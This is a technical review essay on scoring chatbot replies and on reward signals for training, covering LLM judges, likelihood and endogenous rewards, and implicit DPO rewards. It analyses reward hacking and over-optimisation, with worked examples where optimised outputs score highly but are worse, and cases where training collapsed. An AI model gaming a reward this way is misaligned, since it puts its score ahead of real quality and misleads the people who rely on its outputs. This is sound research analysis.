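The calculation assumes that the raters are all trying to measure the same thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. It uses news summaries rather than conversations. A group of three experts and a group of five crowdworkers each rated all 1,600 summaries. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

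The crowdworkers were consistent with one another. Each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the ceiling for their coherence ratings is 0.91, slightly higher than the experts' 0.89. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. The crowdworkers' ratings depended on which article was being summarised and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. From the smallest judge model to the largest, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.

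Narayanan can't say what caused the split. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts saw each other's first-round scores before rating again. Seeing those scores probably also made their errors more alike. If so, their true ceiling is lower than 0.89.

The same thing may happen with conversations. The FED ratings come from crowdworkers, the USR ratings from dialogue researchers and the counselling ratings from clinical experts, so some of the differences between datasets may come from the raters. Testing this would require a dialogue dataset rated by two separate groups, and Narayanan found that few datasets of any kind publish such ratings.

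### Do LLM judges favour probable text?

The main weakness of likelihood scores is that they favor predictable replies. An LLM judge could share this weakness because it is also a language model, even though its score doesn't include the reply's probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that most judges favored predictable replies more strongly than people did.

A judge's own writing tends to be especially probable to it, so favouring probable text could look like favouring itself. Meng and colleagues checked for self-favouring by having GLM-5 rate the conversations that GPT-5 Nano had written and rated. GPT-5 Nano gave its own conversations 4.45 on average and GLM-5 gave them 4.69, which the researchers take as evidence against bias. That comparison alone is weak, because GLM-5 may give higher scores in general. It did score three of the five other models higher than GPT-5 Nano did, but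 the average gap over all five was only 0.13 points, so GPT-5 Nano doesn't seem to have favoured itself. However, GPT-5 Nano ranked its own conversations first, while GLM-5 ranked Phi-4's first. The check also doesn't show whether the judges favour probable text in general, since nobody measured how probable the conversations were to either judge.

The 30-model study also checked GPT-4's ratings on the FED replies, which have human ratings for every quality. It ranked the models once by GPT-4's ratings and once by the human ratings. The two rankings had Spearman correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 for four of the five qualities, but only 0.55 for specificity. The lower correlation may be another hint of a bias toward predictable text, which would probably distort specificity the most because stock replies are predictable but not specific. The study doesn't test whether this bias is the cause.

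## What changes when a score becomes a training target?

A correlation with human ratings measures how well a score agrees with raters on one fixed set of replies. Training on the score makes high-scoring replies more common, including kinds that were too rare for any rater to see. A few replies that the score badly overrates can therefore matter more than the correlation.

### Searching for a high score

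Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise a score. The chatbot writes n replies to the same context, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality and score of the replies each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8, which is higher than any figure in the table above of six metrics on nine datasets. Suppose also that one reply in 1,000 is an outlier with a quality of −3 and a score of 5. If the score is a likelihood, the outlier might be a reply that keeps repeating the same phrase.

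The freaks lower the correlation only to 0.77, and a test with 300 rated replies has a 74% chance of containing none of them.

| Replies per context (n) | Average score of the chosen reply | Its average quality | Chance that it is a freak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.9 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −3.0 | almost 100% |

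Up to n = 100, more searching gives better replies on average. At n = 1,000, the score is still rising, but the chosen reply is worse on average than one picked at random. Raising the score past the point where quality starts to fall is called over-optimisation, the usual form of reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning searches harder than this because it also makes high-scoring replies more likely in the next round. With the same numbers, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives 8% freaks and an average quality of 0.5 when β = 1. When β = 0.5, it gives 75% freaks and an average quality of −1.8.

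### A reference-free score as a text generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that every score of this kind has such a weakness. One can describe a text generator as a function that scores an output $y$ for an input $x$, together with a search for the output with the highest score. A reference-free metric $r(x,y)$ is also a function of the input and the output, so adding a search turns it into a generator:

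$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \; r(x,y)$$

No system can score higher than one that outputs $\hat{y}$, the text that maximizes the metric. Researchers who rank systems by the metric therefore know in advance that this system will rank first, even against one that writes better text.

Deutsch and colleagues optimised three metrics to see what the highest-scoring outputs look like. Prism-src, the translation equivalent of reply likelihood, scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. COMET-QE is trained on human judgements of translations. QuestEval generates questions from a document and its summary, then checks whether each text can be used to answer the questions generated from the other. The researchers optimised Prism-src with ordinary beam search, which extends several promising translations token by token. For COMET-QE, they reranked candidates from an existing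 translation system, and for QuestEval, they built summaries by adding whichever sentence raised the score most.

These simple searches beat every competing system on the metric they optimised, in every language pair tested and on both sets of summaries. On German to English, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But the optimised texts were often average or worse on metrics that compare the output with a human reference. On one set of news summaries, those optimised for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with the reference.

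The optimised texts also outscored the human references everywhere. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover ("Kater"). "Kater" also means tomcat, and searching for a high Prism-src score produced the translation "he has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4 per token and the correct reference scored −1.6, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.67 and 0.20. Even systems not optimised for Prism-src usually outscored the references. For German to English, only one system scored lower than the human translations.

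This is convincing evidence that a text can score highly without being good, but weaker evidence of how large the gap between score and quality is. Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of the optimised texts, because a fair comparison would have meant rating all the other systems again. A good summary can also score poorly on a metric like ROUGE because its wording differs from the reference.

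A further experiment used each metric's optimised output as a human reference. The similarity of a system's translations to that output correlated with the system's metric score, on average at 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that using the metric is roughly the same as comparing systems with the metric's own best output. I think they read too much into system-level correlations, because good translations tend to resemble one another and both measures could be tracking quality. Earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, which Deutsch and colleagues discuss, found no sign that similarity to Prism-src's own output distorted the metric's rankings.

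The argument applies equally to a reward model trained on human preferences, which also computes a number from the context and the reply. So it isn't a reason to prefer trained reward models to likelihood scores. That choice depends on how bad each one's highest-scoring replies are and how soon training reaches them. COMET-QE was less likely than the other two metrics to rank machine output above human text, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because it learned from human judgements.

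### A reward need only improve on the current policy

Deutsch and colleagues object to using these metrics to measure progress, which requires a metric to score better text above its own best output, $\hat{y}$. A training signal only has to rank the policy's better replies above its worse ones, and training can stop long before the policy reaches $\hat{y}$.

The formula for the best policy makes this exact. Fix a context, let $q(y)$ be the true quality of a reply, and write $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that $\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$. A larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation. Differentiating $\log \pi_\lambda(y)$ with respect to $\lambda$ gives $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$, and so

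$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}\big[q\,(r - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r, q)$$

A little more optimisation improves the average reply to a context whenever score and quality are positively correlated among the policy's own replies to it. So training on a score that ranks "the powerful cat" above a human translation could still improve a translator that mostly writes gibberish.

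However, the covariance is taken under $\pi_\lambda$, which changes during training. In the freak example, the covariance starts at 0.78 and turns negative once β falls to about 1.1, because by then the policy produces enough freaks to outweigh everything else. A positive correlation measured before training only guarantees that the first small step goes in the right direction. Checking whether further training helps requires rating replies from the trained policy.

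### Rewarding a model for its own likelihood

Now let the reward be reply likelihood, computed by a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. Then $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the KL penalty refers to the same $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

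Suppose three possible replies have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, we square them and divide by the total, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11 instead of 2, and the first reply's probability rises to 0.996. The order of the replies stays the same however small β is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, and point out that it can't create information the model didn't already have.

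Sharpening can do damage when probability is split among many good replies. In the earlier example, 1% of people asked for their name say "I don't know", and 90% give one of 1,000 equally common names. If we ignore the other 9%, training with β = 1 raises "I don't know" to 11% of the replies, and β = 0.5 raises it to 58%. With β = 0.25 it exceeds 99%, so the trained model almost never gives a name, even though the reward came from the starting model, which almost always did.

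These results are for the summed log-likelihood. Using the average per token as the reward can change the order of the replies. In the first section's example, the twenty-token reply becomes more probable than "Good for you" once β is below about 0.32. That might be an improvement, but repetitive text also has a high average.

Some methods compute the reward with the policy as it changes, instead of a frozen copy. The objective is then

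$$(1-\beta) \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If β is greater than 1, the best policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\beta/(\beta-1)$, which is sharpening again. If β is 1 or less, the maximum puts all the probability on a single reply, the one the starting model found most probable. So below that threshold the penalty no longer preserves any variety at all. (For replies of a fixed length, rewarding the average per token lowers the threshold to 1 divided by the length.)

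Huang and colleagues motivate using a model's own likelihood as a reward by observing that models are often better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Finding a model's most probable answer to a prompt can be computationally very hard, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model might therefore give a good answer a higher probability than any other and still seldom write it. They tested this with seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest likelihood. This often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. On a set of maths problems, correct answers from Phi-3.5-Mini were noticeably more probable than wrong ones.

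Maths problems usually have one right answer, so a model doesn't have to spread its probability over thousands of good replies. We shouldn't expect the same benefit in small talk.

The derivation also assumes that the same model serves as the reference policy and supplies the likelihood score. If a different model $p$ supplies the likelihood, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, p^{1/\beta}$, and training with a better model can then lead the policy to favor replies to which it previously assigned lower probability.

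### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model already contains a good reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They write that it could make the separate reward-modelling stage obsolete.

At each position, a language model computes a number for every possible next token, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let $c_j$ be the context plus the first $j-1$ tokens of the reply, $f(c_j, y_j)$ the logit of the next token, and $\alpha$ a scaling constant. Li and colleagues interpret the logit as the total value of choosing that token, including what comes later. They get the reward for the token by subtracting the value of the position it leads to:

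$$r_j = f(c_j, y_j) - V(c_{j+1}), \qquad V(c) = \alpha \log \sum_{v} e^{f(c,v)/\alpha}$$

Since $\alpha \log \pi(y_j \mid c_j) = f(c_j, y_j) - V(c_j)$, the reward for one token is also $\alpha \log \pi(y_j \mid c_j) + V(c_j) - V(c_{j+1})$. Adding up the tokens cancels all the $V$ terms except the first, taking the value after the last token as zero:

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

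The second term depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to every reply to that prompt and does not affect pairwise accuracy or the best policy. For a whole reply, the endogenous reward is therefore reply likelihood, and training a model on its own endogenous reward raises its starting distribution to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$.

Li and colleagues prove that this helps, but their theorem assumes that the training text came from an optimal speaker, who chooses each reply with a probability proportional to $e^{r^*/\alpha}$, where $r^*$ is the speaker's true reward up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the same assumption as near-optimal expert demonstrations. Under this assumption, the log-probability of a reply measures its quality by definition. But people who write online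 or in film scripts don't choose replies this way. In the example above, the assumption implies that "I don't know" is a better answer to "What is your name?" than any actual name, because it is eleven times as common.

The theorem also compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that training reduces the model's shortfall relative to the optimal speaker. If $H$ is the length of the reply and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in any token's log-probability, the starting model's shortfall is at most about $H^2\varepsilon$, and the trained model's is at most about $H\varepsilon$.

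On RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs, the method reached a pairwise accuracy of 70.2% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the same as the best of four trained reward models (70.1%). Prompting the same Qwen model as a judge gave 64.6% at best. Li and colleagues' score was not quite the likelihood of the chatbot's reply, so the 70.2% is not a result for plain likelihood.

First, the benchmark template puts the reply in the user's message, under a heading that labels it as a response. The model therefore computes how likely a user is to type this reply after the query, not how likely the model is to give it.

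Li and colleagues also weight the tokens by position, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. On RM-Bench, each token counts for 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 3% of the first token's weight. In a 200-token reply, the first 49 tokens have about three quarters of the total weight. With these weights, the $V$ terms no longer cancel, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. What remains depends on the overall level of the logits. The model's probabilities don't determine that level, because adding the same number to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged.

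Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, with a frozen copy of itself as the reward and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8. In this experiment, each token counted for 5% less than the one before, with no minimum. In a 300-token solution, the last token has about two ten-millionths of the weight of the first, so the final answer has almost no effect on the reward.

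In the one published example, the original model drifts into writing Python code and makes up the code's output, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution. Sharpening could well produce that change, since rambling is improbable at the start of an answer. But the experiment had no control with a meaningless reward, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites evidence that even random rewards can help some base models. The gain of 5.8 points is therefore weak evidence that the reward is higher for good solutions than for bad ones.

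Li and colleagues say that repeating the procedure would gain nothing, because the trained policy is already optimal for its own reward. This is true if training has no KL penalty and reaches the single most probable reply. With a penalty, each repetition sharpens the policy further. With β = 1, the probability of the reply that started at 0.5 rises to 0.66, then 0.87, then 0.98.

### What happens when training continues

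The test closest to conversation used open-ended writing. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing samples, then trained it further using the average log-probability per token under the fine-tuned model as the reward. Its average score across nine benchmarks rose from 72.3 to 74.2. The judges were language models, which tend to favour predictable text more than people do, so human raters might have seen less improvement or none.

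The writing also became more formulaic, which Wang and colleagues call triviality bias. They had three stronger models pick the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The average reward was −1.11 for those sentences and −1.08 for the others, so a higher reward didn't indicate better writing. Training on the reward probably raised the benchmark scores by removing bad sentences.

The correction adds a second term to the reward, the log-ratio of the token's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, with less weight on tokens that are already probable. This raised the average score to 75.9. Using the correction without the likelihood gave 68.3, below the score before any reinforcement learning. Pointwise mutual information had a similar problem with bad grammar.

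Most other work on rewarding a model's confidence uses maths, where answers can be checked. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 problems with five such rewards. One of them, majority voting, has the model solve each problem eight times and rewards the solutions that reach the most common answer. At first this worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied four training settings, and the same thing happened with nearly every combination. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps before it did.

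Two of the rewards were forms of reply likelihood. As one would expect, training on the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, and training on the average log-probability led to repetition.

A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse under majority voting by only about 40 steps. A stronger penalty might have delayed it longer, but the policy would also have learnt less.

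He et al. also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's most probable answer was right and only made that answer more probable, as the sharpening formula predicts. They also trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, and it still began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. So an improvement on a benchmark doesn't show that the reward favored correct answers on the training problems.

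Wrong rewards seem to cause the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), majority voting again improved the model at first, and then the model deteriorated rapidly. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the cases where the majority was wrong, but identifying those cases requires the correct answers, which majority voting was meant to make unnecessary.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) contrast these rewards with the likelihood of a reference answer, which, unlike them, brings in information from outside the model. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit.

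None of these experiments trained a chatbot for small talk. I would expect the collapse to come sooner there. In maths, majority voting can group different solutions that reach the same correct answer, but there is no similar way to group the many good replies to a remark about the weekend.

### Does pairwise accuracy predict the result of training?

Developers usually choose reward models by their pairwise accuracy on a benchmark, but a more accurate score can select worse replies. In the example with the freaks, the score has a pairwise accuracy of 79.4%, because freaks appear in only 0.2% of pairs. A noisier score, with a correlation of 0.6 and no freaks, has an accuracy of 70.5%. Yet when the scores are used to choose among 1,000 replies, the average quality of the chosen reply is 1.9 with the noisier score and −0.9 with the more accurate one.

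*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on the usual benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on independent tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed stable and the results were better. Scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, generally rose with the reward model's quality, but a higher score didn't always mean a better policy.

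*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) made the largest of these comparisons, training one policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results. Accuracy on CARE, the researchers' own benchmark of cultural knowledge, explained more than 60%. So pairwise accuracy can predict the outcome if the pairs resemble what the policy will be tested on. The evidence is less convincing because CARE's makers also chose the tests.

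*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim with much weaker evidence. Its accuracy ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All the reported coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the study ranked only six reward models. With six models, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

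The link is weak partly because accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors do no harm in training and some even help. For instance, a reward model's ranking of two replies hardly matters if the policy will never write either one. The paper's alternative measures give more weight to harmful errors. They usually predict the trained model's performance better than accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

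In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues trained language models with different rewards and checked which benchmark measures predicted the results. Their benchmark has 16,038 human preference pairs, plus 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, with each answer marked as correct or incorrect. With 32 answers per prompt, researchers can run best-of-n selection and see whether the top-scoring answer gets worse as n grows, which a test on pairs can't show.

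## Can a reward be read off a model trained on preferences?

Training a model on preference pairs with DPO changes the probabilities it gives to replies, and these changes contain information about what people prefer. Developers can use them to compute a score for any reply, called the implicit reward. The formula for this score comes from taking the equation that gives the best policy for a reward and solving it for the reward.

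### From the best policy to its reward

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to the starting model times exp(reward/β). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the context, so it cancels when we compare two replies to the same context:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right)$$

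The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward there is a language model whose scaled log-ratio equals it, up to an amount that depends only on the context.

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. If we define the reward of any model $\pi$ as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and put it into the formula, we get $\pi$ back. Every model is therefore the best policy for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains, provided the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives some probability to everything $\pi$ can write. This follows from algebra alone, so it also holds for a model fine-tuned on recipes, whose implicit reward would favour replies that sound like recipes. The log-ratio measures preferences only if the training data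 recorded preferences, so an implicit reward needs as many preference labels as an ordinary reward model.

When DPO begins, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every reply has an implicit reward of zero. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply $y_w$ and lowers that of the rejected reply $y_l$. The size of the step depends on $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the current implicit reward, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly count for more.

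### When the ratio and the likelihood disagree

In the earlier example of people asked their name, 1% of replies before training are "I don't know" and 90% give one of 1,000 equally common names. If people prefer replies that give a name, DPO with β = 1 might cut "I don't know" to 0.2% and spread the other 0.8 percentage points over the names.

| Reply | Before | After | Log-likelihood after | Implicit reward |
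|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 1% | 0.2% | −6.21 | −1.61 |
| My name is John. | 0.09% | 0.0908% | −7.00 | 0.01 |

The trained model still gives "I don't know" twice the probability of "My name is John", so its raw likelihood ranks the worse reply higher. The implicit reward ranks them correctly, and the reward gap of 1.62 corresponds to an 83% chance that a person prefers "My name is John". Raw likelihood reflects both this preference and how common each reply was before training, and dividing by the starting model's probability removes the effect of how common the reply was. With the same rewards and β = 0.5, training would have changed the probabilities more, and raw likelihood would also have ranked the replies correctly.

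In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the two scores on real models. Their benchmark pairs correct answers with wrong ones, and each answer comes in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting. They scored the pairs using 13-billion-parameter models, each trained with DPO on one of four preference datasets, with and without the starting model. They also tested ordinary (explicit) reward models trained on the same four datasets. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

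| Score | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the DPO model | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| Implicit reward | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |

Without the starting model's likelihood, average accuracy is 50.1%, about chance. Length probably explains part of this, because a summed log-likelihood favours short texts, and in RM-Bench the correct answer is the more elaborate one in half of the pairs that differ in style. Dividing by the starting model's likelihood removes most of the penalty on long texts, since that model also gives them a low likelihood.

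### Implicit against explicit rewards

The implicit reward also beat the explicit one in all four columns, but most other comparisons have favored the explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of model on one preference dataset at a time, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs and in over 90% of those on other datasets. On the other datasets, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

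This is odd, because the two kinds of reward model are nearly the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain it in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds from the same language model, with the same preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit reward is the dot product of a learned vector with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes after reading the whole reply. The implicit reward is the usual log-ratio.

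They did this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with three random seeds each, so every test gave 18 comparisons. The training data was 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of chat preferences labelled by GPT-4. The test pairs came from the same source, from GPT-4.1 paraphrases and translations of those pairs, and from maths and code datasets. The paraphrases shared as few words as possible with the originals, and the researchers checked 40 by hand and found 39 valid. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and a difference of less than one point counts as a tie.

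| Test | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit wins / ties / implicit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, original replies | 75.2 | 64.6 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 16 / 2 / 0 |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 4 / 0 / 14 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 7 / 4 / 7 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 0 / 5 / 13 |

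The explicit reward did better than the implicit one when the wording changed but the subject didn't, and it lost that advantage when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens in a reply.

The chat results support this less clearly than the win counts suggest. The explicit reward leads by 10.6 points on the original replies but by only 2.9 on the French ones, because it lost far more accuracy in translation. If tokens fully explained the gap, it should be widest for the translations, which share almost no words with the training data. Razin and colleagues point out that even the original test replies differ in wording from the training replies, which would explain why there is a gap but not why it shrinks. Each test has only 200 pairs, which all 18 runs share, so a gap of three points may be noise.

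A second experiment found a much larger difference between explicit and implicit rewards. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both scored 97% on held-out pairs. On the maths pairs from RewardBench, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. Each of those pairs contains a human solution and a faulty one written by a model, so a reward could score well on them based on who wrote the solution instead of whether the maths is correct.

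### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

The cleanest evidence comes from a toy task in which the prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred replies all agree, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagree, as in "My judgement: no". After training, Razin and colleagues replaced the replies with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit reward ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, though it had been perfect on the original wording.

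For example, suppose the whole reply is a single word. One round of DPO raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit of "no" by 1. The probabilities of all possible words must still add up to 100%.

| Reply | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 78% | 0.45 |
| certainly | 20% | 12% | −0.55 |
| no | 20% | 4% | −1.55 |
| nope | 10% | 6% | −0.55 |

"Certainly" means the same as "yes", but its reward falls because training shifts some of its probability to "yes", and it ends up with the same reward as "nope". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general for one-word replies if training leaves the hidden states unchanged, so an implicit reward scores 50% on pairs of words that never appeared as replies in training, however long the training lasts.

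For an explicit reward, again with fixed hidden states, a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other reply $\bar y$ to a context $\bar x$ by

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = c\; h(\bar x,\bar y) \cdot \big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after the reply and $c$ is positive. The tokens matter only through $h$. If the model represents "yes" and "certainly" similarly, raising the reward of one raises that of the other.

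The corresponding formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new reply with every token of the training replies. When the two tokens are the same, the term works as it does for the explicit reward, but when they differ it can have the opposite sign, most likely when each word would fit in the other's place. That probably explains why the toy task gave 2% instead of 50%. "Certainly" would fit where "yes" stood, so raising "yes" lowers "certainly", and "nope" would fit where "no" stood, so lowering "no" raises "nope". These effects cancel in the one-word example because all four words are alternatives for the same position, but they can add up in the toy task because the agreeing and disagreeing replies begin with different phrases.

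The proofs assume fixed hidden states, but Razin and colleagues trained the whole model in their experiments. They also tested two other possible causes on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the explicit reward from the average hidden state over the reply, and they removed the starting model from the implicit reward. The pattern stayed the same in both cases.

A third kind of reward is the probability that a model trained on the preference pairs says "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. GPTScore did much the same for dialogue, but without that training. This reward scored 71.4% on the original chat pairs and 66.6% on the reworded and translated ones, close to the explicit reward. So a reward made from a language model's probabilities can generalise well, and the weakness comes from using the probabilities of the reply's own tokens.

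### Is the problem that writing is harder than checking?

Lin and colleagues mention another explanation from earlier work. A DPO model has to learn to write good replies, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them, which is often easier. The implicit reward might therefore be worse wherever good answers are hard to produce.

Razin and colleagues reject this because an implicit reward depends on how much a probability changes, and the probability itself can stay tiny. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of answering a problem correctly. Multiplying the probability of every correct answer by 2.7, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one, makes the log-ratio of every correct answer about one point higher than that of every wrong answer. The implicit reward then ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but the model still has less than three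 chances in a billion of solving the problem. In general, a reward gap of $\delta$ requires the probability of a correct answer to rise by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but there is no known fast method for finding one in a large network. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. When they had the implicit model write a route for each network, none was valid.

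This refutes the claim that a model must learn to write correct answers before its implicit reward can distinguish them from wrong ones. It doesn't show that the double role is always harmless, because the task has one kind of error and very uniform answers, unlike conversation.

### Where implicit rewards do well

Implicit rewards did better on code both when Razin and colleagues trained them on chat (83.0% against 75.4%) and when they trained them on maths (74.0% against 60.4%). On maths, the chat-trained ones did much better on one dataset and about equally well on the other, so the advantage may have more to do with the dataset than with maths. The RM-Bench result fits this pattern, because maths and code make up half of its average. Razin and colleagues leave open why a change of subject helps the implicit reward.

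Both explicit and implicit rewards can also improve a model through further training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, had it write new replies, used one of the two rewards to label them, and trained it again. After two of these extra rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. An implicit reward can also credit each token separately, since the log-ratio of a reply is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that developers can use these token rewards for further training.

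### Results on reward-model benchmarks

On *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the best explicit reward model scored 89.0 and the best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B, scored 77.4. The gap was widest on four older preference datasets, which include the benchmark's only multi-turn conversations. On these, the DPO models among the top 20 scored between 48% and 56%, close to chance, while the seven highest-ranked models, all explicit, scored between 71% and 76%. Some of these explicit models may have been trained on similar data, which would give them an advantage.

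The 21 top models listed in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) are all explicit reward models or LLM judges. This may only be because developers had stopped entering DPO models by then.

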